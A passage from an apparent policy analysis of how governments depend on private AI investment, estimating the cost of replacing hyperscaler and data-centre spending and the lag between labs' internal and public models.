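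The gap is wider than any of these comparisons suggest, because labs have models they haven't released. If a lab uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, a public model a year behind the products on sale is sixteen months behind what the lab's own staff use. A public lab would need about 2.4 times as much computing to close those extra four months. Outsiders don't know how long each lab waits, so they can't say how much this adds to the gap. The delay makes no difference to a translation office, but it matters a great deal to officials trying to judge what AI will be able to do next year, because they will be planning around an outdated model.

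### Replacing private investment

Investment dependence is the hardest kind to reduce by building AI. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone plans to invest $195–205 billion in 2026. If Alphabet halved its investment, a government would have to spend about $100 billion a year to make up for it, about half of what Congress spends on all research and development. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so $100 billion would add about 2 million H100-equivalents each year.

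Public funding for Europe's gigafactory programme would be about €400 million a year in its first phase, less than 1% of that amount. Some part-public projects are much larger. Epoch's list of supercomputers includes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that a local company, G42, would build and American companies would help run. It would cost about $190 billion, based on Epoch's estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre. Such a project increases a state's stake in the success of American AI companies, so it is a poor model for reducing dependence on them.

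Private investment could also fall for non-political reasons. Epoch projected in June that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If lenders became nervous, companies would cut back at about the same time, and a government would have to replace the investment just as its tax revenue was falling.

The sums are smaller for a country worried about losing one data centre, but $38 billion is still more than six times what Tesla invested in its Brandenburg factory. Much of that money never reaches the local economy, because servers make up about 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre and most countries import them. Once built, the site costs only about $0.9 billion a year to run. A finance minister who mainly wants the construction jobs could replace them for much less than $38 billion by building railways,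 housing or hospitals.

That would work less well for the United States, where the chip designers, cloud companies and labs are based. A new railway could replace the construction jobs there, but not the profits, share prices and tax revenue that come from selling AI to the rest of the world.
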